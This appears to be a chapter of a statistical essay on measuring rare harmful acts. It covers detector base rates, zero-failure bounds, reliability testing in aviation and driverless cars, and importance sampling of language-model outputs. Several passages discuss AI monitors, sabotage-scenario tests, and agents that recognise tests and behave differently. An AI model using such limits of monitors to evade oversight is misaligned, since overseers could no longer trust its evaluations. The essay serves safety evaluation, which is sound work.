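Someone who cannot predict the act from the model's record may look for a warning sign instead, such as a suspicious phrase in its reasoning or a high score on a monitoring program. The quality of such a sign has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of real cases in which the alarm goes off. Specificity is the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent. Suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and that the act occurs on 1 occasion in 10,000. Over a million occasions:

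| | Harmful act | No harmful act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 49,995 | 50,075 |
| No alarm | 20 | 949,905 | 949,925 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 1 alarm in 630 is correct. The detector catches four harmful acts in five, but harmless occasions are so much more common that its 5% error rate on them produces almost all the alarms.

The classic analysis of this problem is Meehl and Rosen (1955), *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. Writing for clinical psychologists, who used test scores to classify patients, Meehl and Rosen argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rate alone would. The detector above fails this standard. It makes 50,015 mistakes in a million occasions, whereas always predicting "no harmful act" would make 100. Meehl and Rosen complained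 that researchers almost never reported base rates, so readers could not check whether most psychological tests met the standard.

A later study, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, describes how Meehl and Rosen saw their colleagues mistake the probability of the sign given the condition for the probability of the condition given the sign. In the example above, the first is 80% and the second is about 0.16%.

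Even a very accurate test can give mostly false positives when the condition is rare. *Diagnostic testing in psychiatry* works through the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand and a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. If 100,000 people take the test, 99 of the 100 who have the disease test positive, but so do 999 healthy people. Only about 9% of the positive results are correct.

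The calculation is quicker with odds. The likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, or 80/5 = 16 for the detector above. Multiplying the odds before the alarm, 1 to 9,999, by 16 gives odds of about 1 to 625 after it. For more than half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed about 10,000. To reach that ratio, a detector with 80% sensitivity could raise at most one false alarm per 12,500 harmless occasions.

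Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, objected that the trap applies only to predictions from a single sign. In their example, with a base rate of 100 per 100,000, a rule combining three variables identified 70% of the true cases and raised no false alarms. A rule that never raises a false alarm is correct whenever it raises an alarm, whatever the base rate. But the odds calculation already implies this, and the example doesn't show that such rules are easy to find.

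Combining signs can still help a great deal. If two detectors like the one above made independent errors, and an operator counted only the cases where both gave an alarm, about 1 in 40 of these joint alarms would be correct, though the pair would catch only 64% of the harmful acts. When detectors react to the same superficial features, as they often do, their errors are not independent and the gain is smaller.

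Meehl and Rosen's standard also counts every mistake equally. A needless check may take somebody a few seconds, while a missed act may destroy a company's records. Checking 630 alarms to stop one such act could be sensible, but automatically shutting down the system 630 times probably wouldn't be.

### The record of predicting suicide

Researchers have tried harder to predict suicide than any other rare human act, because a correct warning could save a life. In 1954, Rosen argued in *Detection of Suicidal Patients* that the statistical limits on predicting suicide apply to any infrequent event.

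In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Franklin and colleagues combined 365 studies that had followed people over time, with 3,428 estimates of how well some characteristic predicted suicidal thoughts or acts. Prediction was only slightly better than chance for every outcome, no broad category of risk factor did much better, and accuracy had not improved in 50 years. Franklin and Ribeiro explained in a summary for general readers that hopelessness, earlier self-injury and hundreds of other characteristics do predict suicidal behaviour, but each only slightly better than guessing. Few studies had examined several factors together, and Franklin and colleagues recommended machine learning, which can combine many.

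*Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least .80. But for most of them, no more than 1% of the people they marked as likely to die by suicide did so.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms identified 45% of the people who died by suicide and correctly ruled out 95% of those who did not. The likelihood ratio was about 10, lower than the detector's in the example above. With a base rate of 0.7% a year, about 6% of alarms were correct. In the general population, where the base rate is about 0.01% a year, the same likelihood ratio would make 0.1% of alarms correct.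 Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk scales and too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They rated only three of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

They warned in particular about studies that compare known cases with controls. If half the people in a study have harmed themselves, the base rate is 50%, and at a likelihood ratio of 10 about 91% of alarms are correct. That figure falls sharply when doctors apply the algorithm to ordinary patients, because far fewer of them harm themselves. Case-control studies also reported a higher sensitivity for self-harm, 82% compared with 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Developers of AI monitors can easily make the same mistake by testing a monitor on transcripts, half of which contain misconduct.

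Clinicians usually need to know about the next few days, but narrowing the period makes prediction harder still. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves in the year after they leave a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so in the first four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, which is better than the pooled results, 58% of alarms would be correct for the year but only 30% for the four weeks.

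Ranking people by risk works better than forecasting what any one of them will do. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* used health records to score visits to mental health specialists for suicide risk. The 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the later suicide deaths, but 0.26% of the patients in that top 5% died by suicide within 90 days. A health service could expect about 26 deaths among 10,000 such patients in that period, but could not know which of them would die.

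Psychiatrists disagree about how useful this is. *Suicide prediction models* (2020) examined critics' claim that such tools have no clinical value and concluded only that the existing ones are suboptimal. Their usefulness depends on what follows an alarm. Spittal and colleagues mention a simulation in which contacting and following up patients could be cost-effective under some conditions. Admitting hundreds of people to hospital to prevent one death would be much harder to justify.

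### Epstein's exception

Epstein concluded in 1980 that single acts are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a trait. He made an exception for events that involve a person so strongly that the event's effect outweighs incidental features of the situation, and gave novice parachutists as his example.

This exception is consistent with the √r ceiling, because the correlation r measures how far lasting differences between people show up in single acts. When an event makes everybody act alike, a trait has few differences left to predict, so r may be close to zero even if the act is easy to predict. For example, if 99 of every 100 novices have a racing heart at the aircraft door, a forecast that the next one will too has a 99% chance of being correct, and knowing that novice's character adds almost nothing.

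Psychologists call such situations strong, and those that leave people free to act in their own way weak. Krahé reports an experiment by Monson and colleagues in which extraversion scores predicted behaviour better when the situation put little pressure on people to act in an extraverted or introverted way. A forecaster can predict the act in a strong situation without knowing the person, but knowing the person helps more in a weak one, still within the √r ceiling.

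Epstein's exception concerned results that an experimenter could repeat, and he didn't claim that traits could predict what a particular person would do on a dramatic occasion. The exception also requires that someone has already observed how people respond to the event. A forecaster can use it for parachute jumps because thousands of people have jumped, but not for an emergency no one has faced.

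### What copying changes

Some of these limits exist because psychologists cannot put the same person through the same day twice. They therefore cannot separate circumstances from pure chance in a person's accidents of the day. Revelle and Condon's true score, an average over infinitely many repetitions, is hypothetical for people for the same reason. Testers can come much closer to it with an AI model, because they can restore the model to the same state and give it the same prompt a thousand times.

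The formulas also show how much these reruns can improve a forecast. Suppose again that a model's overall rate is 1 in 10,000, but all its failures come from a few unusual prompts, on which it fails 95% of the time. Somebody who knows only the overall rate still faces a ceiling of .01, while somebody who knows how often the model fails on the prompt in question can predict the act with a correlation of about .97. In general, if failures are rare and come from prompts on which the model fails with probability q, this correlation is about √q, or about .58 when q is one third. If the failures are spread evenly over all prompts, q is 1 in 10,000 and knowing the prompt adds nothing.

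Knowing the failure rate on a specific input matters most just before a dangerous act. An operator whose AI agent is about to change a company's payment system has the exact input, so it could run twenty copies of the agent on that input in a simulated payment system before letting the real one proceed. If the agent fails on a third of runs with this input, the chance that all twenty copies behave well is about 3 in 10,000. If it fails once in 10,000 runs, all the copies will almost certainly behave well, but the danger on that one occasion is also small. The test takes twenty times the computation, so an operator would probably reserve it for acts that are hard to undo. It fails if the agent recognises the simulation and behaves differently there.

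Rerunning an AI system can't show how it would respond to prompts that nobody has thought of. An updated system is also in effect a different subject, so the old version's record is evidence about a closely related system.

Copies of one model also make the totals more informative, because their records together describe a single subject. A provider running 10,000 copies can accumulate a million occasions without waiting centuries. But identical copies share the same faults. If a phrase that triggers a failure spreads among users, many copies may fail in the same afternoon. Such clusters violate the independence that 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ requires. For the same overall rate, clustering makes both a month with no failures and a month with hundreds more likely.

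The large number of ordinary runs also helps in checking alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 12,500 is hard to confirm with psychiatric patients, but an AI provider can run a detector on millions of past conversations and have people examine a sample of its alarms. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it requires real cases of the act. Testers can write artificial cases or instruct a model to misbehave, but a detector that catches those may still miss real ones.

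## Working out what a test without failures shows

A test without failures cannot rule out a rare act, but it does make high failure rates unlikely. A short calculation gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with such a test.

### The rule of three

Take again a model that commits a harmful act at a rate p. The chance that n independent runs, in the same mix of situations as real use, are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. By convention, testers report the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%, and they call it the 95% upper bound:

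(1 − p)ⁿ = .05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. The researchers credited the statistician Hanley, who published the rule in 1983, and advised using it with more than 30 patients. For a surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate is 3%.

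| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful acts in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain that if the true rate were above the 95% bound, a test of that length would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, a conclusion that needs further assumptions.

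We can also start from an assumed failure rate and calculate the chance of a clean test. A model that fails once in 10,000 runs on average has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905). A model that fails ten times as often still has about a 37% chance. If its developer adjusts it after each failed test and the adjustments have no effect, it has about a 75% chance of passing within three attempts. A reader who sees only the final clean test would not know about any earlier failures.

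A model that meets the required limit can still fail the test. Suppose a regulator demands 3 million runs without a failure as evidence that a rate is below one in a million. A model with a true rate of one in 3 million, well within the limit, would fail 63% of the time. A model would need a true rate of about one in 58 million to have a 95% chance of passing. A tester can plan to allow failures, but the test must then be longer. With one failure in n runs the bound is about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n, so a test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs to support the same claim.

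Adding up the bounds for several acts can give too high a bound on their combined risk. Suppose testers check the same 1,000 runs for ten kinds of harmful act and find none. The ten bounds of 0.3% add up to 3%, but none of the runs contained any of the ten acts, so the bound on the chance of any of them is still 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the general point that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism.

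### Many samples of the same prompt

The rule of three counts independent runs, and two runs of one prompt are often not independent. If the first is clean, the second is more likely to be clean too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of samples per prompt and ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. Suppose a tester uses 100 prompts with 10 samples each and assumes a correlation of .5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × .5 = 5.5, so the 1,000 runs count as about 182. The bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. The earlier formula for the error of an average, A/P + B/(P × R), leads to the same 182 if half of the variation lies between prompts and half between runs.

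For a rare act, the correlation is roughly the chance that a prompt which has produced the act once will produce it again. At a correlation of .5, the model would misbehave in half of its runs on a bad prompt, so ten samples would almost certainly expose any bad prompt in the test. Since the 100 prompts included none, at most 3% of prompts are bad by the rule of three, which limits the overall rate of misbehaviour to 1.5%, close to the 1.6% from the design effect. If instead some bad prompts fail nearly always and others hardly ever, as in the beta-binomial model often used for such data, the bound is about 1.0%.

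A tester can't estimate the correlation between runs of the same prompt from a test without failures, because there are no failures to correlate. The tester can still give a range for the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.3% if all runs are independent to 3% if the ten samples of a prompt always agree. The 3% bound holds whatever the correlation is, because the first runs of each prompt alone make up a test of 100 independent runs.

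Extra samples of the same prompts soon stop helping, as with any average. At a correlation of .5, 100 samples of each of the 100 prompts would count as 198 independent runs, while one run of each of 1,000 different prompts would count as 1,000. Repeated samples help more for acts that could occur on almost any occasion, such as the accidental file deletions in the first section, because the correlation is close to zero.

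*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives several other reasons from software engineering why runs can depend on one another. A program may receive a series of similar inputs that all trigger the same fault. A first failure may corrupt the program's internal state and make later failures more likely. The program's surroundings may also become steadily more demanding, as when an aircraft flies into worse weather. An AI agent working through a long task in one session could plausibly be subject to all three, so a hundred steps of one session are not a hundred independent tests.

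Salako and Zhao found that assuming independence does not always lead to overconfidence. They also found cases in which a record without failures justifies less confidence than a record with some failures. This can happen because clustered failures also produce long stretches without failures, while a few isolated failures would be evidence against clustering.

### From a bound to a forecast

Someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know the probability that its next million uses will all go without failure, which the rule of three does not provide. Bayesian statistics can provide it, but the forecaster first has to state a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible failure rates before the test.

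The simplest choice is a uniform prior, on which every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Averaged over all these rates, the chance of n clean runs is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean runs is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that m more runs will be clean after n clean ones:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean runs, the next run has a 99.9% chance of being clean. The next 1,000 runs have about an even chance of all being clean, and the next million have about a 0.1% chance. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) derives the equivalent result for hours of operation: a program that has run for some period without failure has a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failure. Someone with no other knowledge of the program must therefore observe a billion hours without failure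 to have even odds of a billion more.

With a uniform prior, the rate has a 95% probability of being below about 3/n, which matches the conventional bound. But the uniform prior is an odd way to represent ignorance, since it implies that before the test the forecaster expected the model to misbehave in half of its runs. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. It lowers the bound to about 1.9/n and raises the chance of a second clean period from 50% to 71%. Littlewood and Strigini tried a third prior and found that it gives no usable forecast when there have been no failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that forecasters should put what they know into the prior, since supposedly neutral priors can give conflicting results.

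A strong enough prior can make almost any test look adequate. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of a program that must have a 50% chance of surviving a million hours, when the developer can test it for only 1,000. They calculated what an observer would have to believe beforehand to accept the program after 1,000 hours without failure. One prior that is just strong enough already gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours. The test raises this to 50%, so nearly all of the observer's confidence comes from the prior.

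Such a belief therefore needs evidence of its own. Littlewood and Strigini examined several possible sources:

- **Earlier products made by the same method.** If a method has succeeded five times out of five, the uniform prior gives it a 6 in 7 chance of succeeding on the sixth, which is far too weak for a demanding requirement. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.
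- **A margin of safety.** An engineer can build a bridge for heavier loads than it will carry. Software has no such general measure of stress, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs.
- **Proof.** A mathematical proof can show that a design has a certain property, but the proof may contain a mistake, and the design may not match the real world.

Developers of AI models have the first of these in their records from earlier versions. They could also get strong evidence from a part of the system that is not a neural network. If an agent has no permission to delete backups, the chance that it erases them depends mainly on the software that enforces permissions, which is usually much simpler to check. Zhao and colleagues suggested something similar for driverless cars, in which a simple subsystem can bring the car to a safe stop.

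They also proposed a way to use such evidence without claiming too much, which they call conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor does not need to specify a whole prior and states only one belief, for example 80% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000. The method then finds the least favourable prior that is consistent with this belief and calculates the result from it. For a test without failures, their formula gives the following numbers of clean runs for 95% confidence that a rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000:

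| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |

The rule of three requires 30,000 runs. A well-founded prior confidence of 90% therefore reduces the number of runs needed by more than two-thirds, but a prior confidence of 50% doesn't reduce it. Salako and Zhao add that assessors who doubt that runs are independent need a minimum level of confidence before they start. If they start below that level, even favourable results will eventually reduce their confidence that the system is reliable enough.

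### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers ran into these limits long before anyone tested language models. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), by two NASA researchers, considers flight software that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. A program that just meets this limit fails about once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

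Fixing faults as they appear does not shorten the testing enough. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault they found. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold, but the accumulated testing time rose almost 12-fold. Frequent faults show up early and developers remove them, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the count of clean runs has to start again. The same applies when a developer retrains an AI model after a failed safety test.

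Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail once in a million executions, and their failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicted. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Butler and Finelli also calculated that if each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure, so a tester who assumed independence could underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

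If a developer uses one AI model to check another and each has passed 1,000 test runs without a failure, multiplying their 0.3% bounds would give a joint failure rate of at most one in about 110,000 uses. The multiplication is valid only if the two models fail independently, and testing them separately gives no evidence of that. If the developer tests the pair together 1,000 times without a joint failure, the bound on joint failure is 0.3%.

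Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input in use but can be tested quickly. For a system that receives ten inputs a second, testing in real time takes over a million years. For one that receives a single input a month and can process each test input in a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days. They set this case aside because it doesn't fit aircraft control, but it is closer to the situation of AI developers, who can also run many copies at once. Three million one-minute runs take about 50 hours on 1,000 parallel copies. If each run is a half-hour task for an agent, they take about two months. Computing time may then be less of an obstacle than writing 3 million realistic situations that are not near-copies of each other.

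Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their basic message in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after 20 years. They noted that requirements had become stricter, from a failure probability of no more than one in 10 million per demand for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station to one in a billion for a newer British design. They also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, beyond which nobody could demonstrate reliability. They had claimed only that every kind of evidence has limits, which depend on the system and change with technology.

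Once cheap computing made very long simulated tests feasible, the main doubt moved to whether the simulation, and the procedure that judges each output, were trustworthy. In AI testing that judge is often another model. If it detects only a share s of the harmful acts, a test of n runs with none reported gives a bound on their rate of 3/(n × s). At a sensitivity of 80%, 1,000 clean runs support a bound of about 0.38%, and at 50% they support 0.6%.

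Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged that some practitioners they respected thought probabilities for design faults wasted effort and invited self-delusion. They replied that people who disagree about which practices make a system safer are already disagreeing about probabilities. The international standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult. Another response is to rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper cites guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the rest of the plant's safety has to come from separate mechanisms.

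### Driverless cars

The best-known modern version of the argument is *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they do no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To show the same for reported injuries, the fleet would need only two months without one, and for reported crashes, one month.

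Kalra and Paddock then calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are better than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet. Detecting a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. They called even these figures optimistic, partly because human driving is getting safer. The American death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

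A contributor to an engineering mailing list, in a thread on *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, asked why the test fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in less than six months. In 14 years they would cover 8.8 billion miles, the distance that Kalra and Paddock gave for measuring the death rate to within 20%. The calculation is correct, but a fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads is hard to distinguish from a product on sale. The evidence would arrive quickly only because the public was already bearing the risk, as happens when a developer learns about a model's rare failures from millions of users.

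*Automated Driving System Safety*, a 2020 engineering paper, objects that the estimates in billions of miles rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The objection does not apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which Kalra and Paddock calculated with the exact formula. It also matters less for their larger figures, which imply dozens of deaths. They considered the bell curve acceptable above about 30 deaths.

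In the third reply, Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too strict to verify by driving, but argue that Kalra and Paddock left out what engineers know before a car reaches the road. Conservative Bayesian inference can use this knowledge to make some claims feasible to support. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees, provided that confidence is already relatively high before the road tests begin. Kalra and Paddock had also recommended simulations and other methods alongside driving, so the disagreement is mainly about how much such evidence should count. Zhao and colleagues also pointed out that cars receive updates and move to new places during the test, so the miles are not all driven by the same version of the car in the same conditions.

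### Sample sizes in a model's safety report

Anyone can apply the same arithmetic to the report that a developer publishes with a new AI model. The relevant figures are the number of different prompts or scenarios, the number of runs of each, and the number of failures. A percentage alone is not enough, because an observed failure rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% if there were 50 runs, but only up to about 0.006% if there were 50,000. Rounding can also hide failures. A model that failed 4 of 1,000 runs has a safety score of 99.6%, which a table in whole numbers would show as 100%.

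The next table gives the bounds for four designs with no failures. The last column treats each prompt as a single run, which is the safest assumption.

| Prompts × runs of each | Total runs | Bound if runs are independent | Bound at a correlation of .5 | Bound from prompts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 50 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 7% | 14% |
| 100 × 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
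| 1,000 × 10 | 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.16% | 0.3% |

The first row matters most for severe acts. Testing whether an agent would sabotage its operator's work requires detailed scenarios with files, emails and a motive, so a tester may build only twenty and run each one fifty times. The tester can then truthfully report 1,000 clean runs. But if each scenario either always triggers the sabotage or never does, the test has only twenty independent observations, and one in seven situations of this kind could still trigger it.

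These bounds apply only to situations like the ones tested. If the testers chose scenarios that tempt the model, the rate in ordinary use is probably lower than in the test. It may be higher if the scenarios left out whatever triggers the act, or if the model recognised that it was being tested.

Even under ideal conditions, a test of 10,000 independent runs with no failures cannot rule out a rate of 300 harmful acts per million uses. Developers who need to rule out much lower rates can do millions of varied runs, find evidence that justifies a strong prior, or use methods that estimate a rare act's probability without waiting for it to happen.

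## Measuring a rare output from a single prompt

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge after a few words, so that one ends in a refusal and the other in instructions for a crime. The elicitation probability is the chance that one response to a given prompt shows the behaviour in question. If it is 1 in 1,000, a tester who asks once has a 99.9% chance of not seeing the behaviour.

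The software can instead take the most probable token at every step, which gives practically the same answer every time. Many safety tests collect one such answer per prompt, so they miss the less probable answers that users will sometimes get if the product uses some randomness.

According to *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt only once misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. The paper recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for decisions about deployment. Samples of that size are enough to find prompts that a model answers inconsistently, but far too small to reveal a failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

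### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, such as one asking how to make a convincing fake passport. They used no jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording that get a model to ignore its safety training. For each request, they collected one deterministic answer and then 10,000 random ones.

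| Model | Requests with a harmful deterministic answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% is five requests and 74.0% is about 232. The number of samples could also change which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but it answered more harmfully after 1,000 samples per request.

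In the last column, a request on which the model fails once in 10,000 tries counts the same as one on which it fails half the time. The figures also depend on the judge, a separate model that scored each answer from 0 to 1. Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer that reached 0.75 warned that forging a passport is illegal and then listed the general steps, so an answer counted as harmful isn't necessarily dangerous.

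If the judge wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 refusals, a model that always refused would appear to fail at least once on 63% of the requests. The judge seems to be more accurate than that, because even if every flagged Olmo-3-7B answer were a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. Unless the judge errs much more often on the other models' refusals, most of the 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B must be real.

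### Sampling from a substitute

A tester using repeated sampling needs 100,000 answers to a single prompt to see about ten failures at a rate of 1 in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate that measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 takes around a million answers.

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating rare events with fewer samples. Applied to a language model, it has four steps:

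1. Make a substitute, an altered copy of the model that misbehaves more often.
2. Give the substitute the prompt many times and have a judge mark the harmful answers.
3. For each harmful answer, calculate a weight, which is the probability that the original model would write exactly that text divided by the probability that the substitute would.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

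If the original gives an answer x the probability p(x), the substitute gives it q(x), and the tester draws k answers, the estimate is

(1/k) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the harmful answers.

The third step is possible because both models assign a probability to every token, and multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

The weights correct exactly for the substitute's extra misbehaviour. If the substitute writes a harmful answer x with probability q(x) and the original writes it with probability p(x), each occurrence is counted as p(x)/q(x). On average, the answer therefore contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x), and adding these contributions over all harmful answers gives the original's true rate. The substitute must have some chance of writing every harmful answer that the original can write, since an answer it never writes contributes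 nothing.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully once in 10,000 times and the substitute does so 20% of the time. If the alteration made every harmful answer more likely by the same factor of 2,000, each one has a weight of 0.0001/0.20 = 0.0005. Of 500 answers from the substitute, about 100 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original rate. The number of harmful answers will vary by chance, but about 95% of such tests would give an estimate between 0.8 and 1.2 in 10,000.

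Five hundred answers from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time. Estimating the rate by counting, as precisely as 500 answers from the altered model allow, would take about 1.25 million answers from the original, or 2,500 times as many. The reduction is much smaller in practice because real alterations raise the probability of some harmful answers far more than others.

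### How close the estimates came

Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from a substitute for each model and compared the resulting estimates with counts from 10,000 answers by the original. They chose each substitute by comparing several candidates on a tenth of the requests. The estimates generally agreed with the counts and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For rates of around 1 in 10,000, 500 samples were enough.

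They also tested two models on harmless but leading questions, 20 meant to elicit flattery and 20 meant to elicit invented facts. One asked about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as counting at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

The counts are unreliable at the lowest rates. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the count was zero. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 contains a harmful answer about 10% of the time, and the count then overstates the rate at least tenfold. The comparison is therefore a weak test of the method's accuracy at rates below about 1 in 10,000. For one request, the method estimated Phi-4's harmful-answer rate at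 5 in a trillion, which is too low to check by counting.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, checked much lower rates by choosing events whose probability they could establish independently, such as particular tokens appearing in the output. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. With a substitute for the smaller model and 128 samples per estimate, the error for events rarer than 1 in 10 million stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, averaged over the events. A tester can still distinguish one in a billion from one in a million with an error of that size. For the rarest token events, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting, including the computation needed to make the substitute.

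### When the substitute misses a kind of failure

Importance sampling is right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the original has two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The substitute writes A 19.99% of the time and B only 0.01% of the time. It still gives harmful answers 20% of the time, as in the earlier example, but a B answer now has a weight of 0.5.

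In 95% of tests with 500 samples, no B answer appears and the estimate is half the true rate. When one appears, it adds .5/500 = .001 to the estimate, which is then more than ten times too high. The errors cancel when averaged over many tests, but a single test will usually give an estimate that looks precise and is too low.

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, to write secure code and measured how often it still wrote insecure code. In their main example, the model had to compare two secret tokens. An ordinary equality test counts as a failure because the time it takes can reveal part of the secret.

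Importance sampling worked well on short expressions like this one, where failures took a single form. On longer functions, failures took several forms. For one such function, direct counting found 21 failures, a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but importance sampling estimated about 1% of that rate. The substitute produced none of the failing programs that counting found. For another function, the estimate was 11 times too high because a single rare failure accounted for most of the weight.

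Reichherzer and colleagues also tried extrapolation. They measured the failure rate in one substitute and used the probabilities of its failures to estimate how quickly the rate would fall as the substitute became more like the model of interest. They extended this trend to the model of interest. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the direct count. For the function whose failure rate importance sampling had underestimated a hundredfold, the extrapolated rate was only 31% too high.

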